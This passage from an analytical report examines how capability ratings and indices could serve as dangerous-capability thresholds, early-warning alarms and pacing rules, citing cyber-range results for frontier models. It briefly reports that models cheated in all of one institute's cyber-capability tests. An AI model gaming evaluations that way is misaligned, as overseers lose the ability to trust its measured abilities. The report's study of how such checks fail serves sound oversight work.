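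Errors in the ratings carry over to forecasts made from them. Suppose models rated 1400 solve 50% of a benchmark's tasks and models rated 1500 solve 80%. If the trend predicts a model rated 1500, but 50 of those points come from a chattier style that voters like, the forecast should use 1450. On a logistic curve, that gives 67%, not 80%.

Apollo's researchers forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with simple harnesses would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and the best agents would score 87%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% by Anthropic's count and about 74% with a simple harness on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The forecast for the best agents was about 6 points high, and the one for simple agents was about 20 points low. The researchers had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason longer,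 which would explain why the forecast for simple agents was too low. They also expected a good harness to matter much more than it did.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids depending on any one contest. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points better should score 73% if the slope is 0.1 and 88% if it is 0.2. Epoch AI finds the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all the available scores.

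This is close to the Elo formula, with benchmarks as the opponents. The main difference is the slope, which lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Elo fixes the size of a point with the constant 400, so one anchor is enough to set the scale. The index has no such constant and needs two anchors, so Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The index can compare models that never took the same test, provided other models link them. It shares a weakness with rating pools, which is that adding results can change the score of a model that hasn't changed. Meta's Muse Spark scores 154.6 in one Epoch AI table and 152.6 in another, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

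Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. The size of this acceleration depends heavily on GPT-4, which led the index for about a year. Without GPT-4, the earlier trend is about 11 points a year. One can read the earlier period as slow progress, or as one early leap followed by a year in which other models caught up.

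The trend gives a checkable forecast that a new leading model in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. The record in the September data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, and no model released by mid-August had beaten it. Going that long without a new record is not unusual, since o1 held the lead for over three months.

A broad index can also correct an impression given by a single rating. DeepSeek V4's Codeforces rating of 3206 would suggest no gap between Chinese and American models, since it was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's 3168. *DeepSeek-V4* places the model 23rd among human competitors. On the index, however, it scored just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. This agrees well with the findings of CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which estimated from its own tests that China's best models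 were roughly 8 months behind America's.

### Forecasts in hours

METR estimates task length with a similar S-shaped curve, but it uses hours of skilled human work in place of a fitted difficulty. The meaning of an hour doesn't depend on which models are in the sample. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated task length doubled about every 3.3 months. The Epoch index rose 12 points between the same two models, or about 3 points per doubling.

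Task length in hours is easier to use in a decision than an index score. A manager can compare a 12-hour task with the work in their own office, but can't do much with a score of 155. Task length is also harder to measure, because someone has to pay skilled people to do long tasks, and those people differ a good deal in speed. Much of the appeal of a contest rating is that it is available every few weeks at almost no cost.

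Measuring results in a natural unit such as hours also doesn't make them apply to other kinds of work. An AI system's success at twelve hours of software work with an automatic check at the end may be weak evidence of how well it would handle twelve hours of negotiation.

### Decades for chess, years for programming

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human. In programming contests, three years and four months passed between GPT-4's rating of 392 and OpenAI's AtCoder wins. That exaggerates the speed somewhat, because AlphaCode had already finished near the middle of the human field in 2022 by generating huge numbers of programs. Measured from AlphaCode, progress through the upper half of the human range took about four and a half years.

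AI also moved from strong performance to the top much faster in competitive programming than in chess. A chess program first won a game against a master in 1978, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 19 years later. OpenAI announced a model at the level of the top 200 competitive programmers in December 2024, and its system beat all the finalists at AtCoder about 19 months later. According to Understanding AI, this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning such a contest. The change at the olympiad also took only a year. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes NVIDIA's 2026 score as the first by an AI to beat the top contestant's on any of the olympiad's problem sets.

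AI improved faster at competitive programming than at chess for several reasons. Chess programmers mostly worked in small teams and waited for better computers, while AI companies could multiply their computing power by spending more. Language models also began with a vast amount of human code to learn from. An automatic judge can mark millions of practice programs, so developers can train models directly on the results.

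Chess shows better than programming how a smooth trend behaves. Its ratings covered so many years that Ray Kurzweil could measure a rate of progress and extrapolate it with some success. In programming, only 22 months separated the first reasoning model from the AtCoder wins, and the ratings published in between came from at least four different setups. A reliable trend would have been available only after the wins it was supposed to predict.

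Programming is more relevant than chess to work that today's general models already do and that a computer can grade. For such work, a forecaster should take seriously the possibility that models will go from good to unbeatable in two years. Neither chess nor programming is much help in forecasting progress on work that is hard to check. Both have long records of ratings because it is easy to tell who won, which also made them easier for machines to master.

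## Ratings and dangerous-capability thresholds

The leading AI developers have said they will strengthen their safeguards once a model can help cause severe harm. A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of ability at which such a promise, or a legal requirement, takes effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds in words, and none uses a contest rating, although a rating might seem a good way to judge whether a model has reached a threshold because a single number is easy to compare with a limit.

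### How the frameworks define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It classes a capability as High if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

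Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced AI models. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In a post updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts with early-warning tests and then assesses the model's capabilities more broadly. The April update also added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

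Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched capability levels with required protections, and the company promised to pause development if it could not provide them in time. In February 2026, it dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI systems. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review.

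Some thresholds concern the pace of progress, and a rating-like index is more relevant to these. OpenAI's framework defines one sign of Critical self-improvement as AI producing a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

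Whether progress has sped up by this definition depends on how one measures a generation. From o1 to o3, the Codeforces rating rose by 1,051 points and the Epoch Capabilities Index by 4. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 4 takes about 15 weeks, so by the index progress is slightly faster than normal. At the pace of published Codeforces ratings since o3, a gain of 1,051 takes about 20 months, so by Codeforces ratings progress has slowed dramatically. The Codeforces result is surely wrong, because o3's rating depended so heavily on its test setup.

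Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, used an index based on Epoch AI's method to check whether progress had accelerated. Tracking changes in a rating-like score is more sensible than setting a fixed limit, because it doesn't depend on the score's absolute level. But a steeper trend doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, which is what a self-improvement threshold concerns. The developer may have bought more computing power, or its human researchers may have made more advances than usual.

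### A rule set at 3000

Suppose that in late 2024 a regulator had required stronger safeguards for any model with a Codeforces rating of 3000 or higher. OpenAI announced o3 that December and later published a rating of 2724 for an early version of it. Google reported 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. That is a rise of 731 points in the 14 months after o3's announcement, or about 52 a month. A straight line between the two ratings crosses 3000 in May 2025.

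The o3 rating allowed up to ten submissions per problem, while the Deep Think rating allowed one. Differences in setup have moved other ratings by 400 points or more. At 52 points a month, a 400-point difference shifts the crossing date by nearly eight months.

| Assumption | Date of crossing 3000 |
|---|---|
| Both ratings as published | May 2025 |
| Both ratings 400 points too high | January 2026 |
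| Both ratings 400 points too low | October 2024 |
| o3 at 2110, its approximate rating with one random answer per problem | September 2025 |

The rule would have taken effect only in February 2026, when Deep Think's rating became the first above 3000 in the published series. Five months earlier, an OpenAI system had beaten every university team at the collegiate programming finals, but OpenAI gave no rating for it. Under this rule, a developer could avoid the safeguards by not publishing a rating.

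The rule could also give different results for the same model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's published ratings are above or below 3000 depending on the setup.

A regulator could fix much of this by prescribing the contests, tools and number of attempts, but chance would still matter near the limit. With a standard error of 70 points, like that of o3's rating by difficulty, a model whose true rating is 3050 has a 24% chance of scoring below 3000. If the developer could run four independent tests and report the lowest score, that chance would rise to 66%. Developers currently want high ratings for advertising, but under the rule those near the limit would want low ones. They also know better than anyone which settings make their models perform badly.

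### The case against a rating as the trigger

Even with a good test setup, the rating scale would still be relative, and it moves with the pool of competitors and the organisers' corrections. FIDE's 2024 correction raised chess players rated 1200 to 1520 overnight. If a law set a limit as a Codeforces rating, the capability it represented would change whenever the website revised its formula for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

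A given rating also has no fixed relation to harm. Programming ratings are decent evidence about similar work, but they overstate some models' wider abilities and understate others'. DeepSeek V4, for example, has a slightly higher published rating than GPT-5.4, and the 3000-point rule would treat them alike. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattacks, it found that the model performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

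Ratings measure a system's usual performance, but people setting safety rules often have to consider the worst it could do. KataGo had a superhuman rating and still lost to an opponent trained to exploit it. With misuse, the concern is more often that a model will occasionally succeed at something harmful. If a model can carry out a harmful step in only 1% of attempts, and an attacker can tell when it has worked, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Succeeding 1% of the time rather than never would barely affect the model's rating.

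Finally, a limit can be too high to test using human opponents. A limit of 3000 was within the human range, but a regulator who wanted a second, stricter limit at 4500 would have no people to test systems against. If a system wins every contest, the results establish only a minimum rating.

The best argument for defining thresholds by rating is that a number is harder to evade than a verbal definition. "Unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" leaves a company plenty of room to decide that its own model doesn't qualify, and the complaint about Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgment applies to some extent to all three. But a rating also depends on judgments, which are hidden in the choice of setup. Outside testers who can publish their findings would restrain a company more than a rating it calculates for itself.

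### A direct test of hacking ability

AISI tests hacking ability by building a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and having a model attack it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

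A much harder range, Zero Energy, took another five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on its machines. AISI did not plant a weakness for the models to find. Each model started without a login on a computer connected to the network. Its only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator.

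AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
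| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results describe a specific harmful act, what it cost, and the defences that failed to stop it, which a company can compare with its own. The results are also directly relevant to OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to new attacks on well-defended targets given a general goal. AISI thinks they support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

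A rating can fail to show such a change because an attack is a chain of steps. If a model completes each of 32 steps with 95% reliability and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the whole attack 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. On the Elo scale, the improvement in each step is worth 287 points, which might look like another good year of progress. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry. But in Kaggle's overall game ratings, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 91 points, for a predicted win rate of about 63%, yet Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, where Sol always failed.

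AISI lists many of the test's own limits. It switched off the models' safeguards, which is right for working out how strong those safeguards need to be, but the results therefore don't show what the public can do with the models. No security staff were watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of those services.

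A perfect record also doesn't show how far beyond the test a model could go. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, and they don't show how difficult a network the model could break into. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a ceiling on a different test, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

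| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 408 points |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 154 points |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 198 points |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

The last column applies the Elo formula to Irregular's success rates. If one rating per model were enough, the gain would be about the same in each row. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so how difficult people consider a challenge is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. Anyone making a safety decision would need to know about both the failure on Elite challenges and the success on Zero Energy, which a single average score would hide.

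Setup also affects the results of direct tests. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm had 18 models attack a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. One of its earlier measures of hacking ability allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so the old limit would have stopped it early. AISI also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, so testers have to read what the model did rather than rely on the final score.

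### Ratings as an early warning

Direct tests are slow to build. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to beat it did so the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. A programming rating is far easier to get. New contests appear all the time, an automatic judge marks the answers, and one pass over LiveCodeBench Pro's problems cost about $200 in 2025. Comparing models with human competitors also helps people outside the field see roughly how strong a model is, at least until it passes the best humans.

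This makes ratings useful for deciding when to run fuller tests, especially if abilities grow faster than a testing schedule assumes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend too. With full tests every six months, task length would grow 1.7-fold between tests at the first rate and 2.4-fold at the second.

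A simple alarm would compare the ratings of a new model and the last fully tested model on the same problems with the same setup, and require a new round of tests if the rating had risen by more than a set amount. Absolute levels and human anchors would then matter much less. If each rating has an independent standard error of 70 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 99.

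| Alarm goes off at | False alarms when the models are equally good | Missed gains of 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 2% | 16% |
| 100 points | 16% | 2% |

The lower setting is better here. A false alarm leads only to running tests that already exist, which takes perhaps a few thousand dollars and some staff time, whereas a missed gain could put a dangerous model into use without the right safeguards. But a 16% false-alarm rate would be hard to defend if the trigger imposed heavy restrictions.

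The alarm should only add tests. A low rating is no reason to skip the direct ones, because a model with a modest programming rating might still be unusually good at hacking or biology. A developer would also need to test on a regular schedule, in case the rating stopped responding to progress.

OpenAI showed similar caution about uncertainty in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, based on test results and expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Under such a standard, the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, and contest results cannot show that.

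### How much better is "significantly greater"?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). The limit would depend on the difference between two models. If a model had "significantly greater capabilities", its developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait.

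Anthropic is trying a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The estimated effects are modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37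 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their forecasts are highly uncertain, but this explanation is convincing. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

The proposal needs a way to decide which models count as significantly better. Programming contests would be a poor choice because the leading systems already beat everyone, and a contest can't separate two models that both solve every problem. A broad index still has room to rise. Suppose the law defined a significant gain as 5 points on the Epoch index, a little over four months of progress at the recent pace. One model's score has differed by 2 points between two of Epoch AI's own tables, so many decisions would be close calls.

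Small steps would be a bigger problem. Suppose a developer releases models that score 160, 162, 164 and 166. None is 5 points better than the one before, so none has to wait, although the last is 6 points better than the first. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would close this loophole, and the model at 166 would have to wait. But the developer could use the model at 164 in the meantime, which is the weakness Gould and Bostock describe.

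Measuring how much a model helps with AI research would be more relevant. Following TasteVal, a law could define "significantly greater" as needing half as much compute to reach the same research result. At the pace TasteVal found, a developer's best model would cross that line about every three months, so a 90-day wait would take up nearly all of each model's time as the developer's best. But TasteVal's error range for Claude Opus 5.5 was too wide to tell whether a model had crossed this twofold threshold.

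A 14-day wait is long enough to run existing tests, since AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days. It isn't long enough to build a harder range if the model passes them all, and neither is 90 days if the next range takes as long to build as the last.

A law could avoid measuring the gap by making every new model wait, which is what Lifland's calculation assumes. That would delay trivial updates along with important ones, but developers could dispute only what counts as a new model. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check such a cap by counting processors and hours, which mean the same thing from year to year.
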